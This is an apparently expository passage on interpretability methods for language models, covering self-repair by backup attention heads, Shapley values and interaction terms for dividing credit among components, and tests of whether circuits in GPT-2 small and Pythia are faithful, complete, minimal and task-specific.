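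Backup responses still occur in the larger models, as the last column shows. In the 12B model, the later attention heads outside the copy-suppression set added a net of only 0.07 logits, but preventing the selected backup heads from responding increased the loss by 0.30, from 0.58 to 0.88. Repair may be spread over more heads, some of which cancel one another, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

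The 70% figure from the Hydra effect experiments therefore does not hold for all language models. The 6.9B Pythia model repaired 32%, and it is about the same size as the model in those experiments, so size alone cannot explain the gap. The methods also differed. The Hydra effect experiments removed whole layers on factual prompts, while the Pythia experiment removed selected heads on prompts with two names.

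The evidence also comes from models much smaller than the largest current ones. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they examined recovery from damaged prompts, not from removed components. Until someone runs removal experiments on larger models, researchers who find a head with a large direct effect but a small removal effect in such a model will have to measure how its later components respond.

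## How does a Shapley value divide credit among components?

Noising, denoising and direct effects each measure a component against one fixed state of the rest of the model. The Shapley value averages a component's effect over many such states, weighted so that the components' scores add up to the total change in the output. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, where players earn a payoff together and must divide it.

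In a neural network, the players are components. A coalition S is the set of players held at their clean activations while the other players have their corrupted ones, and the payoff v(S) is the resulting output. Start with every player corrupted, switch the players to clean one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes at each step. That change is the player's marginal contribution, and the Shapley value is its average over all orders. For n players,

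φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out component i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, chose this rule for networks because it is the only one that meets four requirements:

- The scores add up to the payoff of the full set, measured from the payoff of the empty set.
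- A component that never changes the output, whatever else is switched on, scores 0.
- Two components that are interchangeable in every coalition get the same score.
- If the output measure is a sum of two measures, each component's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

A component can affect the output and still have a Shapley value of 0. Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that do harm when only one is present. If the output is 0 with both or neither and −1 with one alone, each neuron contributes −1 when it is added first and +1 when it is added second, and these average to a Shapley value of 0.

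### The mean of two patching scores

In the three example circuits, A and B are the players, and C responds to what they supply. A player's contribution is its denoising score if it joins first, because it is then the only clean player, and its noising score if it joins last, because all the others are already clean. With two players, these are the only positions, so the Shapley value is the mean of the two scores.

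| Contribution of A | AND | OR | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joins first (denoising) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A joins last (noising) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

B has the same scores. The Shapley value therefore cannot distinguish the three circuits, although the two numbers that it averages can.

The same thing happens in a trained model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, one of the heads that copy the recipient's name in the task with two names. Denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575, but noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. If we treat the head as one player and everything that carries information around it as the other, the head's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 1.43. That average doesn't show that the head can restore much of the behaviour on its own, or that the intact model loses little without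 it.

### Replaceable and indispensable parts can score the same

The problem grows with the number of components. Suppose ten components feed an OR, so any one is enough for an output of 1. In any order, the first component to join raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other nine add nothing. Each component comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each scores 0.1. If the ten components feed an AND, only the last to join raises the output, and each again scores 0.1.

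Deleting any one of the ten components leaves the output of the OR unchanged but reduces the output of the AND to 0. Each component's Shapley value is 0.1 in both cases, and it would also be 0.1 if each one added a tenth of the output.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (Lei You, 2026) proves the two-player case for whole models instead of components. If two models behave identically and either one alone achieves the full score of 1, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, even though removing one and keeping the other doesn't lower the score. In a simulation with a dominant model, a copy of it and a niche specialist, the copy received a high Shapley value and the specialist a low one.

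A value of 1/2 each is still a reasonable way to share credit between identical models, but it doesn't mean that each one is needed. A test that gives both models 0 because each is replaceable can also mislead, since removing both would lose everything.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) scores a variable by its smallest marginal contribution over all orders instead of its average, so a variable that adds nothing in at least one order scores 0. Their example is a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome Y, with random noise added at each step. The payoff is how much of the variation in Y the known variables explain.

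| Variable | Contributions in the six orders | Shapley value | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2/6 | 0 |
| X₂ | 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 11/6 | 1 |

X₁ and X₂ help to predict Y only because they carry information about X₃. Once X₃ is known, they add nothing, so the minimum shows that they are redundant.

The method relies on a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, which means that a component that adds nothing to some coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. An OR circuit satisfies this condition, but an AND circuit violates it because A adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 once B is on. A's minimum contribution is therefore 0, the same as in the OR circuit, so the method would label A redundant even though it is necessary. In the ADD circuit, the minimum is 1/2.

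Zheng and Raskutti suggest applying MinShap to attention heads, learned features and circuits, but acknowledge that strong interactions or changes in how components respond to ablation could violate the condition. Self-repair is one such change. They tested the method in simulations of ordinary prediction problems with 20 input variables. On one simulated dataset, the sets of variables MinShap selected in repeated runs had a Jaccard index (a measure of overlap) of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for removing one variable at a time. On another, the figures were 0.78 and 0.74.

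If null monotonicity holds and contributions are never negative, the minimum is 0 if and only if the component contributes 0 when added last. In a network that an experimenter can patch exactly, an ordinary noising run measures that last contribution directly. The minimum is more useful when each contribution is a noisy estimate, such as when a statistician has to refit a model for every set of variables.

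### What interaction terms recover

An interaction term, which game theorists call a Harsanyi dividend, is the part of a coalition's payoff that its smaller subsets don't account for. For two players with v(∅) = 0, the interaction is v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}), which equals A's noising score minus its denoising score. Each player's Shapley value is its own term plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

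| Term | AND | OR | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Interaction of A and B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A's Shapley value (A alone + half the interaction) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Reporting the interaction beside the Shapley value separates the three circuits.

The sign of the interaction depends on the starting point. Vaidyanathan and colleagues start from the intact model and count the damage from removing components, so the interaction is −1 in an AND and +1 in an OR. They measured it in GPT-2 small for 36 pairs of heads, each with one head that steers the name movers and an earlier head that helps detect the repeated name. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected if the steering heads depend on the earlier ones.

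A head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole does not show which components it interacts with. Four backup heads had negative interactions of this kind, with the corrupted run as the baseline. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so a negative interaction does not establish that a head duplicates the name movers. Head 10.2 behaved more like a true backup, since its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were removed.

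Pairwise interaction scores can also miss interactions among larger groups. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use an output that is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1. Knowing only one or two of the bits doesn't help predict the output, so the model's average squared error stays at 1/2 until it has all three, then drops to 0. Some pairwise indices, such as Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP, give every pair 0. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of size 1/4, because it averages the pair's interaction when the third bit is missing, which is 0, and when it is present, which is 1/2. Neither result shows that all three bits are needed together. A term for the full trio would show this, but the number of possible terms doubles with each added component.

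Aghilar and colleagues instead report the range of a component's contributions. They chose ten heads from the two-name task in GPT-2 small and ran all 1,024 combinations of heads left on and heads replaced by their average output. This gave each head's effect on the logit difference under all 512 settings of the other nine heads. The table shows five of the heads, with figures averaged over five sets of prompts.

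| Head | Role | Smallest contribution | Contribution when the other nine are off | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | steers the name movers | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
| 5.5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 |
| 4.11 | passes on information about the previous word | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| 9.6 | name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

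MinShap would report the column of smallest contributions. Head 8.6 adds 0.32 even against its least favourable background, so none of the other nine heads fully replaces it. Head 10.0 looks harmful when the other nine are off but adds 0.78 in the best combination. Head 9.6 can lower the logit difference by 1.21, which Aghilar and colleagues attribute to the backup heads known from this task. The smallest and largest contributions are each taken from 512 results, so they show what is possible against some background, not what usually happens.

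The pairs of heads fit the pattern of ANDs and ORs. Induction heads, which detect repetition, and the heads that steer the name movers had an average joint gain of 0.383 and almost no overlap (0.003). An induction head and a duplicate-token head, which also detects repetition, had no joint gain and an overlap of 0.226. This suggests that either can do part of the other's job.

### Which components count as players?

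A Shapley value also depends on which components the experimenter includes and how they set the activations of coalition members. Suppose C is a third player in the AND circuit, alongside A and B. If each member is fixed at its saved clean activation, the output is 1 whenever C is a member, so C scores 1 and A and B score 0, which are their direct effects.

Ghorbani and Zou, and Aghilar and colleagues, use a different rule, in which non-members are overwritten and members compute their outputs from the inputs they receive. Under that rule, the AND circuit outputs 1 only if all three components are members, so each scores 1/3. In OR, C scores 2/3, and A and B score 1/6 each. In ADD, C scores 1/2, and A and B score 1/4 each. The three circuits therefore tie at 1/2 only when A and B are the only players. A component's contribution when added last is still its noising score, but its contribution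 when added first is no longer its ordinary denoising score, because the later players are overwritten and cannot respond.

Every position in the order is equally likely, so among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the noising score gets only 1/144 of the weight in a head's Shapley value. On average, half of the other heads are missing when a head joins, so much of the Shapley value describes a badly damaged model, which may behave very differently from the intact one. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) raises the related concern that Shapley's axioms come from economics and do not transfer intuitively to explaining a prediction.

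### Shapley values inside networks

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (units that each detect a pattern across the image). They measured each filter's contribution to the network's accuracy, switching filters off by fixing their outputs at their averages. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. The top filters are therefore necessary as a set for the network's accuracy, although the experiment does not show that each one is necessary.

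Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, use the same scores to keep a network from forgetting old tasks when it learns new ones. After each task, they freeze the highest-scoring filters and leave the rest free to change. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, split into a series of tasks. It reached 41.3% accuracy with 10 tasks and 25.6% with 50, compared with 40.15% and 24.5% for DyTox, a rival method that stores 20,000 old images. These figures compare complete methods, so they don't isolate the benefit of the Shapley ranking. Duplicate filters are a potential weakness, because they split their credit and could all score too low to be frozen.

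A Shapley value can also divide the credit within a single head. An attention head compares a query from one position with keys from other positions to decide where to attend, and then copies the corresponding values. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat the query, key and value as three players, each taken from the clean or the corrupted prompt. The payoff is how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. The query's share is

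φ_Q = 1/3 [v(Q) − v(∅)] + 1/6 [v(QK) − v(K)] + 1/6 [v(QV) − v(V)] + 1/3 [v(QKV) − v(KV)],

which needs only eight combinations per head. In GPT-2 small, the name movers get most of their score from the query, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that earlier heads steer them through their queries. The heads that do the steering get most of theirs from the key.

Saurez and colleagues used these shares to weight the connections between heads when building circuits. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, their circuits scored 0.06 on a measure of distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is a perfect match. Two gradient-based methods scored 0.03. The comparison tests the whole procedure, so it does not show whether Shapley weights work better than equal ones.

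Some scores called Shapley values don't measure how much a component contributes to the model's answers. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) ranks heads using a payoff based on how unpredictable their attention choices are. The pair term has the opposite sign from the paper's general formula, so heads that share information with others score higher instead of lower. Pruning the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4 on maths problems, compared with about 38 for random pruning. When Bouchaffra pruned 12% of heads or fewer, random pruning sometimes did better. The results support the ranking as a rule of thumb, but they are not evidence of how much each head contributes to the answer.

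### The cost of averaging

Ten components have 1,024 coalitions, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so researchers estimate them by sampling coalitions or orders, as *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) explains. One random order of the 144 heads takes 145 model runs and gives one marginal contribution for each head.

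The estimates can be noisy, especially when a component matters only in rare positions. In the ten-part OR, each component contributes 1 in a tenth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so the standard deviation is 0.3. After 100 random orders, or about 1,000 runs, the standard error is 0.03, which is still 30% of the true value of 0.1.

Ghorbani and Zou reduce the computation by skipping coalitions so small that the network has stopped working, and by continuing to sample only the filters whose estimates are still too close to the cut-off for the top 100. On a network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling took about 100,000 samples, while the adaptive version took fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. These shortcuts identify the top filters well but give less precise scores for the rest.

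### Integrated gradients as the continuous version

Integrated gradients applies the same idea to components that change gradually. If we divide each component's change from corrupted to clean into thousands of tiny steps, we can treat every step as a separate player. When the steps are taken in random order, all components have covered almost the same fraction of their distance at any moment. The activations therefore move along an almost straight line from corrupted to clean, and each step contributes its size times the slope of the output with respect to that component at that point. Adding up each component's contributions gives the integrated-gradients formula as the steps shrink toward zero. Game theorists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley value.

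Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same scores when the output is a sum of products and no component appears twice in the same product, as in AND, OR and ADD. Otherwise they can differ. If Y = AB² and both components go from 0 to 1, the Shapley value is 1/2 for each, because the output is 1 only when both are on. Integrated gradients gives A 1/3 and B 2/3, because the output changes faster with B than with A along the path. The Shapley value uses only the two end states of each component, but it combines them in ways that may never occur. Integrated gradients avoids those combinations but uses intermediate activations that may not occur on any prompt. EAP-IG blends the token vectors instead of the components' activations, so it follows a different path, and its scores need not equal Shapley values even for such sums of products.

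### When to divide credit

A Shapley value is the right measure for dividing a total. When dividing a logit difference among heads, for example, the shares should add up to the whole. Shapley values always do, while noising and denoising scores generally do not.

The Shapley value is also a reasonable first ranking when an experimenter plans to remove many components, because each component's effect then depends on which others are gone. But a component with a low score isn't necessarily safe to delete. In the ten-part OR, pruning every component that scores 0.1 or less would delete all ten and lose the behaviour. Recalculating after each deletion prevents this, because the remaining nine would each score 1/9, which is above the cutoff, and the last one left would score 1. Recalculating doesn't help in the ten-part AND, because the first deletion destroys the behaviour.

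A Shapley value averages a component's effect over all backgrounds, whereas a claim that the component is necessary, sufficient or redundant concerns a particular background, so the value cannot establish any of these claims. An experimenter needs the noising and denoising scores to support them. Computing both scores for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 288 patched runs, about as many as evaluating two of the random orders used to estimate Shapley values.

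## When is a whole circuit sufficient, necessary or complete?

Interpretability papers mostly make claims about circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a behaviour together. Scores for single components are not enough to test these claims, so experimenters also edit whole sets of components at once. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, they corrupt everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. To test whether it is necessary, they corrupt only the circuit.

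The tests of necessity and sufficiency are both forms of noising, because they put corrupted activations into a clean run. Noising one component tests whether that component is necessary, while noising everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, because only the circuit stays clean.

### Faithfulness

Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. They measure this by |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the average logit difference of the model M and F(C) is the average when only the circuit C works normally. The smaller this gap, the more faithful the circuit. Their circuit for the task with two names has 26 attention heads and covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages on sentences with three unrelated names, the logit difference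 fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

The MLP blocks kept running in this test. Removing all those after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, so the 87% describes what the 26 heads can do together with every MLP block.

Faithfulness is a harder test than restoring the same components in a corrupted run. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize". But if the experimenter corrupts everything except the neuron, the neuron recomputes its activation from corrupted inputs, and "Prize" does not come back.

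### Completeness

A faithful circuit can leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical, separate circuits and combines their results with an OR. Either circuit is faithful by itself, but an explanation that mentions only one omits half of the mechanism.

They therefore require a complete circuit to keep behaving like the model when both suffer the same damage. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

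|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, let K be the whole of the first circuit. Removing K from the first circuit leaves nothing, while removing it from the model leaves the second circuit, which still does the task.

The AND, OR and ADD circuits show how the tests differ. The table gives scores for a candidate circuit that contains A's connection to C but omits B's. C stays in place because nothing else writes to the output.

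| Score for A's connection as a circuit | AND | OR | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when B's connection is corrupted (faithful if 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fall in output when A's connection is corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Largest incompleteness score | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

A circuit with both connections scores 1, 1 and 0 in all three cases. Only the incompleteness score detects the missing connection in every column. Faithfulness doesn't detect it in OR, and removal doesn't detect it in AND.

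Measuring incompleteness takes a lot of computation because a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and found only small scores. With a greedy search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the score, they found subsets scoring up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

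They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But it no longer matched the model when they removed whole classes of heads from both. Without the name movers, the model lost only 5% of its logit difference, and the simpler circuit lost more. Under the greedy search, both circuits were about equally incomplete.

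An exhaustive search is unlikely to become practical. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that, for networks made of layers of neurons, many versions of the search for a sufficient circuit are NP-hard, and that keeping the network shallow does not generally help. Efficient methods exist for finding a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, but other neurons in that circuit may be superfluous.

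### Minimality

A circuit that contained the whole model would be faithful and complete, so Wang and colleagues also require minimality. For each component v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other components such that, once K is removed, also removing v noticeably changes the circuit's score. Every head in their circuit passed, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

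Niels and Iván show in the post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that these definitions can give strange results. In their example, component A does the task alone, while a second component always outputs −1 and a third always outputs +1. The model adds all three outputs, so the constants cancel. Removing only one constant makes the answer wrong, so the circuit containing all three components counts as minimal, even though A alone does equally well. A circuit made of A and −1 counts as incomplete, but removing −1 makes it complete.

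Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the model. If the two constants form a single component, removing it changes nothing, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. Niels and Iván conclude that a minimality test should remove groups of components as well as single ones.

### Causes that hide each other

Mueller distinguishes two ways that a search removing one component at a time can miss duplicate causes. In preemption, one cause acts and keeps the other from acting, as with a name mover and its backup heads. Removing the active component lets the backup act, so a search can find them in turn. In overdetermination, both causes act at once. For example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks arrive together, and either would have broken it. Removing one rock changes nothing, so the search finds neither cause.

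Components with different functions can also look like duplicates on narrow prompts. In another example from Mueller, one neuron responds to geographical terms, another responds to political terms, and both strengthen a component that predicts country names. On prompts containing both kinds of term, removing either neuron may change little. More varied prompts would show that the neurons have different functions.

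Mueller recommends activating components where they are inactive, as well as removing them where they are active, which would detect both inputs of the OR circuit. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them has some measurable effect.

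### Dependence that stops partway

The second problem is that dependence need not pass along a chain, as in the example of the hiker who ducks a rolling boulder. Let x be 1 if the boulder rolls and d be 1 if the hiker ducks. The hiker ducks exactly when the boulder rolls, so d = x, and survival is

s = 1 − x(1 − d).

When the boulder rolls, x = d = s = 1. Preventing only the ducking gives s = 0. Preventing the boulder from rolling sets x and d to 0 but leaves s at 1. This is because the boulder affects survival through both the danger and the ducking, and these effects cancel.

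According to Mueller, when B depends on A and C depends on B, C is guaranteed to depend on A if every path from A to C passes through B and A can make B take any of its possible values. Single neurons, heads and features in a network rarely meet these conditions, because information has many routes around them. A component can therefore have a large effect on a later component but very little effect on the output.

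This can leave a gap in a published circuit. Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on numbered lists, where it predicts "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit contained an attention-layer feature that promotes the next item in a sequence. The feature had no incoming connections, because the method included only features that affected the final answer. The circuit showed that the model used this feature, but not how the model computed it.

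Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the output measure. In the new circuit, one route ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Another ran from features for commas to features for commas inside lists of numbers. This suggests that the feature responds mainly to numerical sequences, which the original circuit did not show.

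The new search also found features that detect a particular citation format, probably because such citations were common in the prompts. Keeping every local dependency would make a circuit too large to understand. Mueller suggests keeping some when the aim is to explain how a model computes its answer, and leaving them out when the aim is to prune or edit the model. The Pythia example is a single case that Mueller labelled by hand, so it does not show how often circuits have such gaps.

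### Finding AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues trace most incompleteness to OR gates. They treat a circuit as a set of connections and sort the connections that enter each component into AND, OR and ADDER gates, which work like the AND, OR and ADD circuits.

They measure completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking how badly the model then performs. This test is weaker than the one Wang and colleagues proposed. The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND connection, every ADDER connection and one connection from each OR gate. The smallest circuit that is complete by their measure contains every OR connection, every ADDER connection and one connection from each AND gate. In the AND circuit, A's connection alone is therefore complete in this sense, although it cannot produce the output.

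The usual search methods apply noising and look for small, faithful circuits, so they tend to drop OR connections. Chen and colleagues examined three:

- **Greedy search (ACDC)** works backwards from the output and corrupts one connection at a time. If the model's predictions barely change, the connection stays corrupted. At an OR gate, the first connection tested makes no difference and disappears. The second is then the only one left, so the search keeps it. Which one survives depends on the order of testing.
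- **Learned masks (Edge Pruning)** train an on-off setting for each connection, with a reward for faithful predictions and a penalty for size. A second OR connection adds to the size without improving the predictions, so training switches it off.
- **Gradient estimates (edge attribution patching)** score each connection with all the others intact and find neither.

Denoising does the opposite, recovering OR gates in full and AND gates partly or not at all. Chen and colleagues therefore ran each method in both directions. They labelled connections that appeared only in the noising circuit as AND, those only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER.

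They checked these labels on the task with two names in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did little, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The check is not fully independent of the labels, because the searches had already sorted connections by the effect of changing them, but it offers some evidence of the simultaneous redundancy that Mueller found lacking. Cutting one connection leaves the other senders' outputs unchanged, so a backup component switching on cannot explain the small effect of removing one OR connection.

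The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, many ADDER connections appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabeled AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, they appear only there and are mislabeled OR. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 and found that the errors were acceptable when the sizes were about equal. They assume equal sizes in the rest of the paper.

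They then built circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections from the combined noising and denoising scores, using all three methods on three tasks. The tasks were the one with two names, completing a date range with a later year, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its noun ("Many girls insulted themselves").

Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. They also varied less when the researchers repeated each search 30 times with different random seeds. On the two-name task, two noising circuits of 1,000 connections differed by about 22 more connections than two combined circuits of that size under greedy search, and by about 90 more under learned masks.

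Denoising alone gave less faithful circuits. The combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful, apart from the gain with gradient estimates described earlier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity makes it hard to show that their circuits are superior, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. They suggest that the labels could help with controlling models. For example, when one task uses a connection and another works better without it, removing the connection is safe if it is part of an OR gate in the first task.

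The gates mostly fit the known roles of the heads. AND gates tend to combine different functions. For example, name movers receive input from both the heads that steer them and the heads that detect repetition. OR gates tend to combine several heads with the same function. But greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while learned masks found far more ADDER connections, so the counts reflect the search method as much as GPT-2.

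### One task, several circuits

If a model contains OR gates, a task can have several faithful circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a version of this for sets of connections that overlap very little. If two such sets' contributions to each word's score differ by at most δ, and the model's answer scores at least γ above every rival, then both sets give the same answers as the model when δ is less than γ/2. The winning score can fall by at most δ and a rival's can rise by at most δ, so the model's answer still scores highest. The theorem assumes that contributions add and that the model is locally linear. It doesn't show how often such sets exist.

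Makou and colleagues found many circuits for one simple task, continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but there was evidence against separate mechanisms. Each circuit's distinctive connections also helped with the other tokens, and a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

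Many studies take a shortcut and keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. Makou and colleagues also found that this can greatly exaggerate faithfulness, raising accuracy in their experiments by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for duplicates more directly. In each of four models, it removed a circuit for recognising whether something is alive, then repeated the gradient-based search on what remained. The new circuits had almost no faithfulness, so the search found no compact backup for the circuit as a whole.

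This test can still miss backups for part of a circuit. Suppose the output needs A and either B₁ or B₂. The circuit of A and B₁ is faithful, and removing it destroys the behaviour, so it passes the tests of both sufficiency and necessity. A second search after the removal would find nothing, because the remaining components can't produce the behaviour without A. But the circuit is incomplete, because it leaves out B₂, which can do the same job as B₁.

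### Comparing a circuit with random sets

Removing a large set of components will usually hurt a model, whatever the components do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore compared published circuits with random ones and added three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outscore each other on about the same number of prompts. In the independence test, the score of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's score on the same prompt. In the minimality test, every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

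Two circuits in models compiled from short programs passed all three tests, but none of the four circuits from trained models did. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests of independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits in GPT-2 small for the two-name task and for choosing a later year failed all three. Removing about 20% of the connections in the two-name circuit, or about 50% of those in the later-year circuit, did not reduce the circuit's faithfulness.

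The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit that reproduced 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail it, because the model would always score slightly higher. But both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, probably because a random set of that size almost always lacks an essential connection.

Removal gave a less clear result. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from outside it. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, replacing every activation in the model with its value on the corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing the circuit alone. Replacing everything gives the model's normal response to the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that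 removal alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Necessary for this task or for every task?

A circuit can be necessary for a task because the model needs it for almost everything. Li and Subramani test for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using the EAP-IG and RelP circuits that often disagreed in the earlier comparison. They studied five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with two names, a multiple-choice task about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each task, they built a circuit from 1,000 prompts and measured accuracy on 200 others after setting the circuit's outputs to zero.

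Their necessity score compares this with removing a random control set that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

The component-level circuits scored clearly above zero on every task except Boolean logic. But the control set comes from outside the circuit, so it may not always match well. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits, which may leave too few other blocks for a matching control.

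The specificity gap, which needs no random control, is the fall in accuracy on a task after removing that task's own circuit, minus the average fall after removing the circuits for the other five tasks. Li and Subramani repeated everything with individual neurons instead of heads and MLP blocks.

| Circuit | Share of a single prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
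|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, performance on a task fell almost as much when another task's circuit was removed as when its own was. The circuits were therefore necessary for other tasks as well as their own. They consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, and deleting most of a model's MLP blocks damages nearly everything it does.

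The neuron circuits were much more specific but far less consistent, because few neurons recurred across prompts. When Li and Subramani kept only neurons that appeared in at least 85% of prompts, instead of 50%, the necessity score fell from about 51 points to between 5 and 19. The two-name task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of learned features behaved much like the neuron circuits.

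They also removed the components that appeared in one task's circuit but not in another's. Removing those from addition's circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For each remaining task, the removal hurt the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. So a component's absence from another task's circuit was weak evidence that it had a specialised role.

### Removing the rest in any combination

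Faithfulness tests corrupt everything outside the circuit at once, which can hide parts that cancel. In the example with the constants −1 and +1, A looks sufficient because both constants disappear together, but the answer is wrong if only one disappears.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets a stricter standard, in which a part is unimportant on a given input only if the experimenter can remove it, fully or partly, in any combination with the other unimportant parts, without changing the model's output. By this standard both constants are important. Niels and Iván treat them as superfluous because the model does equally well without the pair. Which verdict is more useful depends on whether an explanation should cover only the smallest set of parts that produces the answer or every part that could change it.

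The stricter standard does not guarantee completeness. In the OR circuit, it requires only one of the two inputs. If A is on, Y stays at 1 whether B is fully on, partly on or off, so B counts as unimportant. The incompleteness score detects that B is missing because it involves removing parts from inside the circuit, while the stricter standard varies only the parts outside.

The paper applies the standard to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which the model uses, and trains them so that only a few are important on any input. An average of about 205 pieces were important at each position. There are too many combinations of the other pieces to test them all, so the method uses random removals and an automated search for the most damaging ones.

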